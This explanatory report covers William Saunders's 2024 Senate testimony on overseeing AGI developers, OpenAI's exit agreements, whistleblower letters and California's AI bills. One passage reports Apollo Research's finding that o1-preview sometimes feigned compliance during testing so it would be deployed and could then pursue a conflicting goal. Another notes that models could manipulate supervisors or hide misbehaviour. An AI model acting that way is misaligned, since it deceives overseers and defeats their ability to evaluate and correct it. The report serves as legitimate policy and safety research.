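# William Saunders's 2024 Senate testimony and his proposals for overseeing AGI developers

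## How a former OpenAI researcher came to testify, 2021 to September 2024

William Saunders is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2021 until February 2024. On 17 September 2024 he testified to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He asked for safe ways for employees to report dangers, testing of AI models by outsiders, and an independent oversight body like the one the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had outlined the year before. He had been making parts of this case publicly since June, through an open letter, an essay and his support for a California bill.

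OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) described it to the senators as AI that could act on its own over long periods and do most of the jobs that people do. Building AGI is OpenAI's declared mission, and the company raises billions of dollars on the basis of that goal. The goal matters to Saunders's argument because the worst harms he fears had not happened in 2024. Since OpenAI was openly working towards something far more powerful than its current models, he treated its handling of those models, of security and of its own staff as evidence of how it would handle AGI.

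### Three years at OpenAI

Saunders joined the Alignment team, which later became the Superalignment team. Its job was to prepare for the possibility that OpenAI would build AGI and then systems smarter than most humans. He first worked on scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. His group used language models to write critiques that pointed out other models' mistakes. He then moved to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and came to manage a team of four. On the forum LessWrong, where he posts as William_S, he gives 15 February 2024 as the date he resigned.

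At first, when people asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment", according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a survey of that spring's departures from the company. He later wrote that he had meant to leave mostly quietly, to avoid causing problems for colleagues who still thought it was worth staying. The papers OpenAI gave him when he left completely broke his trust in the company.

### How the exit agreements worked

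OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became the employee's own, over time. Departing employees had sixty days to sign a "general release" or lose their vested equity. A general release is ordinarily a waiver in which two sides give up claims against each other, so even a recruit who read the contract closely had little reason to worry. The document employees received when they left was much longer. It included a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company, and a confidentiality clause that covered the agreement itself.

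Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms in May 2024. By her account, which the blogger Willison reproduced, people who signed could never criticise the company, or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI and left in April 2024, refused. The equity he risked was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, cites press estimates that it was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

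Time pressure made refusal harder. Saunders said in Business Insider's *He quit OpenAI, branding it reckless* (2024) that he had seven days to sign and that the company discouraged him from speaking to a lawyer first. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances* (2024) summarised documents obtained by Vox in which OpenAI resisted requests for more time from at least two other former employees and told one of them that not signing "could impact your equity". OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the sales events it ran, which were the only place they could sell their units, so a critic might keep the equity but never be able to sell it.

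Few people knew about the agreement because its secrecy clause barred those who signed from warning their colleagues. Current employees learned the terms only when they left. Kokotajlo could speak about the agreement because he had turned it down. The duty of secrecy sometimes continued after the policy ended. In *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee recounts being released from the ban on criticism, then noticing that they still couldn't mention the agreement and had to email human resources for permission to talk about it. AIWI counts five people who have publicly confirmed their release, while more than 500 may have signed.

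OpenAI retreated within days of the Vox report. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published incorporation papers from April 2023, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI's equity holding company broad powers to take back units or block their sale. The signature does not prove that he had read those passages, but it weakened his claim that he had not known. On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. Saunders complained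 in June that OpenAI had still not made clear whether its critics could sell their units.

### The senators' letters and OpenAI's reply

The matter reached Congress in July, after anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards Congress had created for informants. On 22 July Brian Schatz and four other U.S. senators (2024) sent Altman twelve questions. The senators asked whether he would permanently drop the non-disparagement terms, whether he would give up the power to keep critics out of share sales, and whether outside experts could test OpenAI's models before release.

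Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. He also pointed to a new safety and security committee and, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), reaffirmed a promise to give 20 percent of the company's computing resources to safety research. OpenAI had made that promise when it launched the Superalignment team in July 2023; Altman now described it as covering safety efforts across the whole company. Kwon wrote that staff had been able to raise concerns anonymously through an "Integrity Line" since March 2024, and that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), OpenAI also said it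 had consulted more than 100 external experts on the risks of its model GPT-4o. Altman announced that the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, the government testing body since renamed CAISI, early access to its next model.

These changes were real, but the company had decided on them itself, and outsiders had little means of checking them. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator with a long record on whistleblower law, asked for copies of the revised agreements on 1 August, after his staff had requested records twice. A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) asked which document would prevail if the handbook and a signed employment agreement conflicted. If the agreement did, the handbook's permission to disclose would do little to protect an employee whose contract forbade it.

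### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Saunders joined twelve other current and former AI company employees in a broader demand, the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Saunders told Business Insider that its principles grew out of the exit agreements and OpenAI's firing of a colleague who had voiced safety and security concerns. The colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says that OpenAI fired him partly over a security memo he had shared with the board. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information.

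The letter's signatories wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An engineer might find, for example, that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon and that managers plan to release it anyway. If no statute forbids the release, the engineer has no violation to report, and the usual ban on retaliation may not apply. The SEC complaint was possible only because securities law covers agreements that stop people from talking to the SEC.

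The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
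4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders gave examples for each principle. He argued that a hotline would not count as anonymous if it reached a single board member who could identify the caller and bury the complaint. He wanted reports to go to the whole board and to someone outside the company at the same time. His example of properly using the last principle was an employee who files an anonymous report, gets no answer by a thirty-day deadline, and then talks to a journalist while revealing as little as possible.

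That last principle drew the most serious criticism. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, that such disclosures could themselves be dangerous, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. The letter partly addresses this, since the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate internal process once one exists. They did not say who decides whether a process is inadequate or has failed. A law could settle that by naming an official to receive reports, and in September Saunders asked the Senate for "a clear point of contact".

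### "Principles for the AGI Race"

On 30 August 2024, eighteen days before the hearing, Saunders published an essay, "Principles for the AGI Race". He imagines himself as a physicist who joins the Manhattan Project to keep Hitler from threatening the world with an atomic bomb, and who then watches the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Plausible arguments about the consequences supported both building the bomb and using it. He concludes that such arguments are a poor guide for people whose picture of the world may be wrong, and he proposes eight rules to limit the damage when that picture is wrong. Two rules cover high-risk decisions. People making them should seek as broad and legitimate an authority as circumstances allow, and should impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. The rest deal mostly with races, and include having an exit strategy and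 seriously attempting the alternatives to racing.

He writes that the thinking began when OpenAI was discussing its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities, such as cyberattack or help with making weapons, into levels of risk. Each level can serve as a capability threshold, meaning that further safety requirements apply once tests show that a model has reached it. The highest level, "Critical", describes systems that could pose a significant danger to humanity. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a model that it knew to be Critical. A senior executive, whom Saunders does not name, asked in effect whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy one. Saunders and several others pressed OpenAI to commit to not releasing High or Critical systems unless it could first reduce the risk. OpenAI adopted the commitment, and Saunders gives the company some credit for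 that.

He remained uneasy about who would decide whether a model was safe enough to deploy. A Safety Advisory Group would give advice, but the chief executive was the main judge and could override it. The framework gave no clear role to anyone outside the company. Saunders connects this to the exit agreements, because OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of the group and then used the member's equity to buy silence towards both the public and the government. He does not claim that this happened, but the company's own paperwork made it possible. Many or all of those who had argued for the commitment have since left.

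Readers on LessWrong challenged the rule about broad authority. One objected that a large audience holds people to the lowest common denominator of its values, so an organisation that tries to answer to "the public" gets misunderstood, communicates less, and may end up speaking only through its press office. The objector preferred that organisations answer to a small group that can examine decisions closely, such as auditors or a nonprofit board, while everyone else watches how that group works. Saunders conceded that his principle was "pretty under-defined" and perhaps too idealistic, but he still thought it mattered whether a company was trying to widen its circle of accountability. His requests to the Senate are fairly similar to the objector's model, since expert testers and an oversight body would do the close examination and the results would go to others.

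### SB 1047 and the Frontier Model Division

The essay also defends SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety and security protocols against catastrophes, defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Saunders knew of no existing law that would stop a company from releasing a Critical model, and he called the bill the best attempt he had seen to check that power. He cared most about the duty to give outsiders information on risks and safety measures, and about the whistleblower protection. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explains that the bill would have let employees report a model capable of critical harm to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, whereas existing law mainly protected reports of legal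 violations.

OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August, stressing its support for federal regulation instead (OpenAI 2024). Saunders and Kokotajlo responded the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. They wrote that Altman had called for regulation before Congress, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". A spokesperson told Business Insider that this mischaracterised the company's position. Saunders replied in the essay that no comparable federal bill was under way, and that OpenAI could have proposed an amendment ending the California law once a federal one passed.

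His dispute with Anthropic, a rival developer founded with an emphasis on safety, was more substantive because Anthropic shared many of his worries. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the original bill created a Frontier Model Division, a state office whose duties included reviewing developers' annual certification reports. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to remove the division. The company argued that AI safety was too young a science for binding standards, and that the division would have a vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product for the first time had exposed many ambiguities. The company preferred a system of deterrence in which developers would publish protocols of their own design and share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

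Saunders replied that the division was the kind of body that could have recruited people who understood the technology to represent the public. It could not have fined anyone and would only have advised the attorney general, but this point understates Anthropic's concern, since developers would have had to consider state guidance and the attorney general could have sued them before any harm occurred. Saunders's better argument is that the threat of liability does little to deter a company that sees no danger, and he expects the first AI catastrophe to come from a company that miscalculated a risk or did not believe in it. He admitted that the division might have worked badly, but thought Anthropic should have tried to improve or replace it, or to reduce the fines.

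Anthropic won most of this argument in the legislature. Amendments in August dropped the division and moved some of its powers to an existing state agency. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It had less success with the whistleblower clause, which it had wanted to limit to false statements about a company's protocol and failures to follow it. That limit would have excluded employees who saw a danger the protocol overlooked. Saunders saw some good faith in Anthropic's second letter. AIWI now lists Saunders among its employees.

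The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, twelve days after Saunders testified. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and scale, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings.

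## What Saunders told the subcommittee on 17 September 2024

Saunders testified alongside Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Blumenthal presided, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official hearing page, *Oversight of AI* (2024). Saunders read a short statement under oath and later answered five questions, all from Blumenthal. He gave most of his reasons in those answers, which Hendrix published the next day in *Transcript* (2024).

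### Security and release dates at OpenAI

Saunders's most serious factual claim was that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A thief who has a copy of a model can run it without the developer's safeguards. His account was first-hand, but he gave no dates, did not explain the vulnerabilities and submitted no documents about them. He did not allege that anyone had stolen a model. He had left in February, so he could not say from experience whether OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities by September.

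He traced the weakness to a company goal called "maintaining research velocity". He said OpenAI was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. Safety testing came under similar pressure, because the company often told customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do, and office politics affected that decision.

Saunders did not name a specific release, so his claim is harder to check than one about a particular launch. He worked on oversight and interpretability research, so he may have seen only part of the release process. Toner cited public reports of similar pressure before the launch of GPT-4o.

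OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September, five days before the hearing, and released a version called o1-preview the same day. OpenAI (2024) reported in the system card, its public safety report on the model, that METR, a nonprofit that examines whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, had o1-preview to test from 3 to 9 September. METR had also had an earlier version since 26 August, but it still could not put a confident upper limit on what the models could do. Six days with the near-final model is very little, which fits Saunders's description, though it does not prove that OpenAI chose the release date first. Other outside experts had been trying out versions of the model since early August.

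Saunders also told the senators that the Superalignment team no longer existed and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources. Jan Leike, who led the team and had been Saunders's manager, had already written publicly that he disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities.

### Checking his two claims about o1

Saunders cited o1, which OpenAI trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as a sign of how fast the field was moving. In high school he had spent years training for an international computer science competition. He testified that OpenAI's models had gone from not qualifying for it to "winning a gold medal", a better result than his own.

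OpenAI's own figures do not support the gold medal under the rules that human contestants follow. Contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics write programs to solve six problems and may submit up to 50 attempts at each. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) explains that about the top twelfth win gold and about half win a medal. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company's entry scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, which put it in the 49th percentile, just short of bronze. The entry reached 362.14 points, slightly above the gold threshold, only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem.

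The difference matters because the olympiad counts a contestant's best result on each part of a problem. A system allowed 10,000 submissions needs to produce a right answer among them, while one allowed 50 also has to work out which of its answers are likely to be right. OpenAI estimated that 50 submissions picked at random would have scored only 156 points on average. The entry was a version of o1 with further training in programming.

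o1 was still a large improvement on OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. On Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, OpenAI placed GPT-4o in the 11th percentile and o1 in the 89th. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reported that o3, the successor to o1, had reached a gold-medal score of 395.64 on the same olympiad problems with 50 submissions. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI system reached gold level at the 2025 olympiad under the same limit. Saunders was wrong about what o1 had done under contest conditions, but right about the direction of progress and roughly right about its speed.

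His claim about biological weapons was more accurate. He called o1 the first system to show steps towards this risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI used almost the same words in the system card and rated the risk "Medium", the second of four levels and the highest at which its rules allowed it to release a model. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o "Low".

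Saunders left out two qualifications. OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, and it found that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so takes hands-on laboratory skill. But Saunders did say "experts", and he did not claim that o1 was already a danger to the public. OpenAI also wrote that the ability might be an early indicator of what later models could do, and Saunders used it to make a similar point.

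### The forecasts

In his statement, Saunders noted that significant gaps remained but said it was "plausible" that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years", without giving a probability. At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders answered a slightly different question, saying he had thought about it and put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10 percent or more. He added that it would probably take longer, and mentioned five or ten years.

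The 10 percent is therefore the chance that a dangerous system will exist, which is higher than the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Saunders connected this estimate with his decision to leave, so he had presumably formed it by February 2024, and his three years would then end around the beginning of 2027.

Saunders did not present a calculation for either forecast. He told Blumenthal that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar possibilities, and in his August essay he recalled colleagues who "would throw around estimates" of a few years. This is good evidence of what people at OpenAI believed, but weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, because colleagues share assumptions as well as information. Gary Marcus, a writer and critic of the AI industry who had also testified to the Senate, interviewed Saunders that August. According to Marcus, in *Scoop*, the two agreed about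 the need for better governance, but Marcus did not expect AGI within a few years.

Saunders's argument depends more on how unprepared he thought everyone was for AGI than on when it would arrive. He testified that AGI could carry out cyberattacks on its own or help create new biological weapons, and that nobody knows how to keep such a system safe and under control. Human supervisors train current models by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing. A system cleverer than its supervisors might learn to manipulate them, or to hide misbehaviour until after its release.

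OpenAI's system card contains a small example of the problem. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, put o1-preview in artificial scenarios where its assigned goal conflicted with its developers' goals. The model sometimes followed the developers' wishes during testing so that they would deploy it and it could then pursue the assigned goal. Apollo had strongly nudged the model towards that goal, and judged that o1-preview could not cause catastrophic harm in this way, but the result is some evidence for Saunders's worry.

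### A contact and legal protection for whistleblowers

Saunders asked for two things that would make it "safe and easy" for insiders to report problems. The first was a clear point of contact. He said employees do not know which part of the government understands a particular kind of AI risk, and they want to talk to someone with the expertise to follow the problem and some ability to act on it. For example, an engineer worried about a biological test result would get little help from a general complaints line whose staff cannot judge the result or demand more information.

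He also wanted the law to protect people who report a suspected harm or risk to society, even if they do not suspect that anyone has broken the law. The lack of such protection is the main complaint of the Right to Warn letter, which he attached to his testimony. He told the senators about OpenAI's exit agreements to show what employees face.

The two requests work better together. Marcus reported from his August conversation with Saunders that confidentiality agreements could still cover much of what a future whistleblower needs to disclose, even after OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism. A named official, such as the attorney general in SB 1047, can receive confidential details without making them public.

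A law would still have to define the risk, because almost any product poses some risk to somebody. Saunders did not tell the senators how serious the risk must be, or how much evidence an employee would need, to make a protected disclosure, meaning a report for which an employer may not retaliate.

### Outside testing and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Saunders wanted the law to require third-party testing before and after a company deploys a model, and he wanted the results shared. He argued that developers might miss a dangerous ability without rigorous tests. He said OpenAI had pioneered some of this testing but had also "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor".

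He did not explain why testing should continue after release, but METR's work on o1 suggests a reason. When METR first ran the models with basic supporting software, they struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. After a little work on that software, o1-preview performed about as well as the best public model on METR's tasks. METR expected more computing time or a little extra training to bring out more ability. Users can make similar improvements after a model's release, so a test before release may underestimate what the model will eventually do.

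Saunders called two proposals from Blumenthal and Hawley's September 2023 framework, an independent oversight organisation and mandatory transparency, "important steps towards these goals".

The framework is a one-page outline from the Office of Senator Blumenthal. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit companies seeking licences, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent the industry from capturing it.

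The transparency duties would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and to companies that deploy it. Independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate the model, and the oversight body would run a public database that includes serious incidents. Other parts of the framework cover liability, export controls, deepfake labelling, and protections for consumers and children. The oversight body could take enforcement action against companies, and people harmed by a company could sue it.

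Saunders's requests only partly match this outline. The senators required testing before deployment but did not specify that outsiders must do it. For the period after release, they relied on incident reports and audits, whereas Saunders wanted further tests. They included nothing on whistleblowers. Saunders did not mention licensing or liability, which Harris and Blumenthal both stressed at the hearing.

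There was also no bill for Saunders to endorse. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reported in 2023 that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year. At the hearing, a year after the announcement, Blumenthal told the witnesses he hoped to have the text very shortly. AGORA's archive copy of the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), made the following day, is marked "proposed".

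### Why he thought companies needed rules

Saunders argued that people at AI companies face "an enormous incentive to be seen as the company that's leading", not that they are indifferent to safety. A company that delays a model to test it properly may immediately lose customers and investors to a rival, but if it doesn't delay, the public bears much of the risk. He told Blumenthal that without regulation, doing the right thing means "going against the grain".

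Saunders had direct evidence from only one company, and he generalized from it to the whole industry. Harris and Mitchell gave him some support by describing how hard it was to get promoted for safety work elsewhere in the technology industry. But OpenAI had let outsiders test o1 and had published unflattering findings, including Apollo's, so commercial pressure evidently leaves room for some safety work. That does not refute Saunders's more specific complaint that the launch date determines how much safety work gets done.

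Blumenthal then asked whether regulation would impede innovation or help foreign competitors. Saunders replied that a large AI disaster would harm innovation more, as the Chernobyl accident had harmed nuclear power. He added that the United States could also lose its lead if a foreign government stole an advanced system before anyone understood its dangers. Each country might then fear that the other would use the system.

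Saunders proposed writing capability thresholds into law, so that companies would know in advance what they would have to do if a system crossed one. Some companies had begun to adopt such policies voluntarily, but no law enforced them. He feared that a company would otherwise wait until the last minute, when it had already spent billions of dollars on a model but had not solved its safety problems, and then want to release it anyway.

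This is a good answer to the complaint that regulation would burden harmless products, since a model below the threshold would face little more than testing. It is less reassuring for a developer whose model crosses the threshold. Saunders gave the example of a system that could help novices make biological weapons but that many people want for good purposes. Its developer would have to stop users from tricking it into giving dangerous help, known as jailbreaking, and he testified that every current system was vulnerable. OpenAI's tests support his claim. O1-preview resisted one set of automated jailbreaks only 44 percent of the time, and the smaller o1-mini 15 percent. Strict requirements at that threshold might have amounted to a ban until researchers found better methods than those available in 2024.

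Thresholds also depend on reliable measurement. In OpenAI's hacking tests, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7 percent of high-school-level challenges, and the final version solved 43 percent. OpenAI still rated the cybersecurity risk as low, but near a legal threshold such a difference could decide which rules apply. It is also easier to show through testing that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. Saunders recognised part of this difficulty by making his argument conditional on rigorous testing.

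Saunders told Blumenthal that companies must prevent theft "before we figure out what they can do". If the law requires strong security only after tests reveal a dangerous ability, a thief may already have copied the model. A workable law would sometimes need to require strong security before a model reaches the threshold, perhaps based on forecasts or tests during training.

### What he left unspecified

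No senator asked Saunders how his proposals would work in detail, and his statement was too short to cover it. The framework he endorsed fills some of the gaps:

| Question | Saunders's answer | Blumenthal–Hawley framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Third parties, whom he did not name | Developers run testing programmes; the oversight body can audit companies seeking licences |
| Who sees the results? | Not specified, though companies "must" share them | Users, deploying companies and researchers get some information; a public database covers models and incidents |
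| Who can stop a release? | Not specified | Licensing suggests a power to refuse, but the senators did not spell it out |
| What are the penalties? | Not specified | Enforcement by the oversight body and private lawsuits, with no amounts |
| Where are the thresholds? | Examples from biology and cyberattacks, but no levels | None |
| Who receives whistleblowers' reports? | A contact with expertise and some ability to act | No provision |

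The power to stop a release is the most important of these gaps, because Saunders's underlying fear was that a chief executive could release a dangerous model over everyone's objections. According to Marcus, Saunders had wanted in August to give external advisory bodies a strong say in weighing risks against benefits. A company can overrule an adviser, but it cannot lawfully ignore a regulator that refuses it a licence. Saunders endorsed the framework's oversight body without mentioning its licences, so it is unclear whether he was asking Congress to create an adviser or a regulator with that power.

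## Responses to the proposals, September 2024 to December 2025

Nobody at the hearing opposed Saunders's request for whistleblower protection. In the transcript that Hendrix published, Toner discussed the Right to Warn letter's complaint that existing law may not cover reports of legal but dangerous conduct. For instance, an employee has to guess whether a safety problem is enough of a financial matter for the SEC to protect her. Toner concluded that the need for protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". Blumenthal agreed that a company might not break any law by failing to build safety features, and that a strict reading of whistleblower law might leave its employees unprotected.

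Mitchell also supported whistleblowers. She wanted an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical question before they took any risk, and suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff. But she doubted that AGI was a sound goal or even a clear idea, saying she did not know what it would mean for a system to have human-level intelligence. She preferred models built for specific tasks, which people can test more rigorously and control better. Her objection weakens Saunders's forecasts more than his proposals, since capability thresholds, for example, can be set without defining AGI.

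Harris told Blumenthal that the date of AGI might not matter much to legislators. He had worked on bias, deepfakes and elections, but when he met researchers who feared human extinction, he found that they wanted almost the same policies as he did: liability, licensing, registration and ways to identify AI-made content. Blumenthal agreed that present abuses were reason enough to act. But the overlap is limited because labels on deepfakes don't prevent the theft of a model, so Congress would still have to decide what to do first.

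### Doubts about regulation

Senator Dick Durbin asked how government officials could regulate companies that understood the technology better than they did. Mitchell thought the government could hire experts, although large technology companies were offering them million-dollar packages. Toner knew several people who wanted government jobs but found the hiring process impossible. Senator John Kennedy asked what good a licence would do. Harris compared it to a medical or law licence, which practitioners can lose for breaking their profession's code.

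Since no witness opposed regulation, Hawley and Blumenthal raised the usual objections themselves. Hawley said that executives often told the subcommittee that Congress should do little, or the United States would lose to China. Toner called this an "all-purpose excuse". She said that China regulated its own AI industry heavily and was struggling to keep up with the United States because of economic problems and American limits on chip exports.

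Toner gave credit cards as an example of regulation leading to innovation, saying that banks developed better card security once regulators made them pay for fraudulent charges. Mitchell said that researchers had found mathematical guarantees of privacy once privacy became a goal, and she wanted government to set goals without dictating methods. A ban on inferring people's gender, she said, might prevent a developer from checking whether its model discriminates by gender. Harris said that AI companies' chief executives had asked for regulation while their lobbyists tried to "kill or hobble" every bill.

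These replies show that regulation does not have to slow an industry, but Saunders's proposals could still slow AI developers. The credit card rule let banks choose how to prevent fraud, whereas compulsory testing before release can delay a product directly. No witness estimated at the hearing how long such delays would be.

### Press, advocates and OpenAI

Some press coverage focused on AGI. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* took its headline from Saunders's forecast. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* also reported his requests for testing and whistleblower protection.

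Specialists in whistleblowing paid more attention to the legal gap. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) reproduced the exchange between Blumenthal and the witnesses. A researcher who attended the hearing argued in Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight* that whistleblower protection matters most when regulation lags behind an industry. The researcher also endorsed Saunders's request for third-party testing in almost the same words, but added that someone must vet the testers. Mitchell had warned the senators that people might pose as researchers to misuse a model.

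OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the testimony. The closest thing to a reply is Kwon's letter to senators, which NDTV reported more than a month before the hearing. The letter covered exit agreements and safety spending, but not Saunders's claim about the theft of models.

Saunders challenged OpenAI again in April 2025, when he and eleven other former employees asked a federal judge to accept a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, which controlled its commercial arm, and was planning to restructure. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025), the group argued that removing the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission".

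OpenAI answered that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. This did not fully answer the objection, because a nonprofit can survive without keeping control of the company. The judge rejected the brief because, she said, it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. Saunders had asked in the Senate for oversight from outside OpenAI, while the brief defended an internal check that was one of the few legal limits on OpenAI in the absence of a regulator.

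### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025, eight months after the hearing, Senator Grassley introduced a bill that would meet much of Saunders's request for legal protection. Three of its five co-sponsors, Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, had taken part in the hearing. A fourth, Schatz, had led the July 2024 letter to Altman. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) traces the bill to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements and does not mention Saunders's testimony.

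U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It would forbid retaliation against anyone who reports what they reasonably believe to be one of the following:

- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
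- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

The clause on danger addresses the central complaint of the Right to Warn letter and specifies how serious the risk must be, which Saunders left open. The standard already protects federal employees, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold expect it to exclude highly speculative fears. An engineer whose tests show that a model gives working help with a weapon would therefore have a much better claim than a colleague who thinks AGI will be dangerous when it arrives.

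The employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with authority to act. The bill would not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups, so it stops short of the Right to Warn letter's fourth principle. It also would not create the expert point of contact that Saunders wanted, so an employee might not know which recipient could understand a test result.

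An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. An employee who won would get their job back with full seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

No contract could waive these rights, and no employer could force the employee into arbitration first. In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the court, and hearings are usually closed to the public. The ban on waivers matters because OpenAI had only promised not to enforce its old terms. Bullock and Arnold note that the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose those terms was unchanged, and that another company could try something similar.

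Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry opposition in June 2025, perhaps because a company could comply simply by not punishing whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that even some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of the whistleblower provisions in its successor, SB 53. Congress still had not passed Grassley's bill by the end of 2025. The bill's supporters tried again in 2026 through a defence bill.

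### California's SB 53

California acted faster. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Scott Wiener. The law applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

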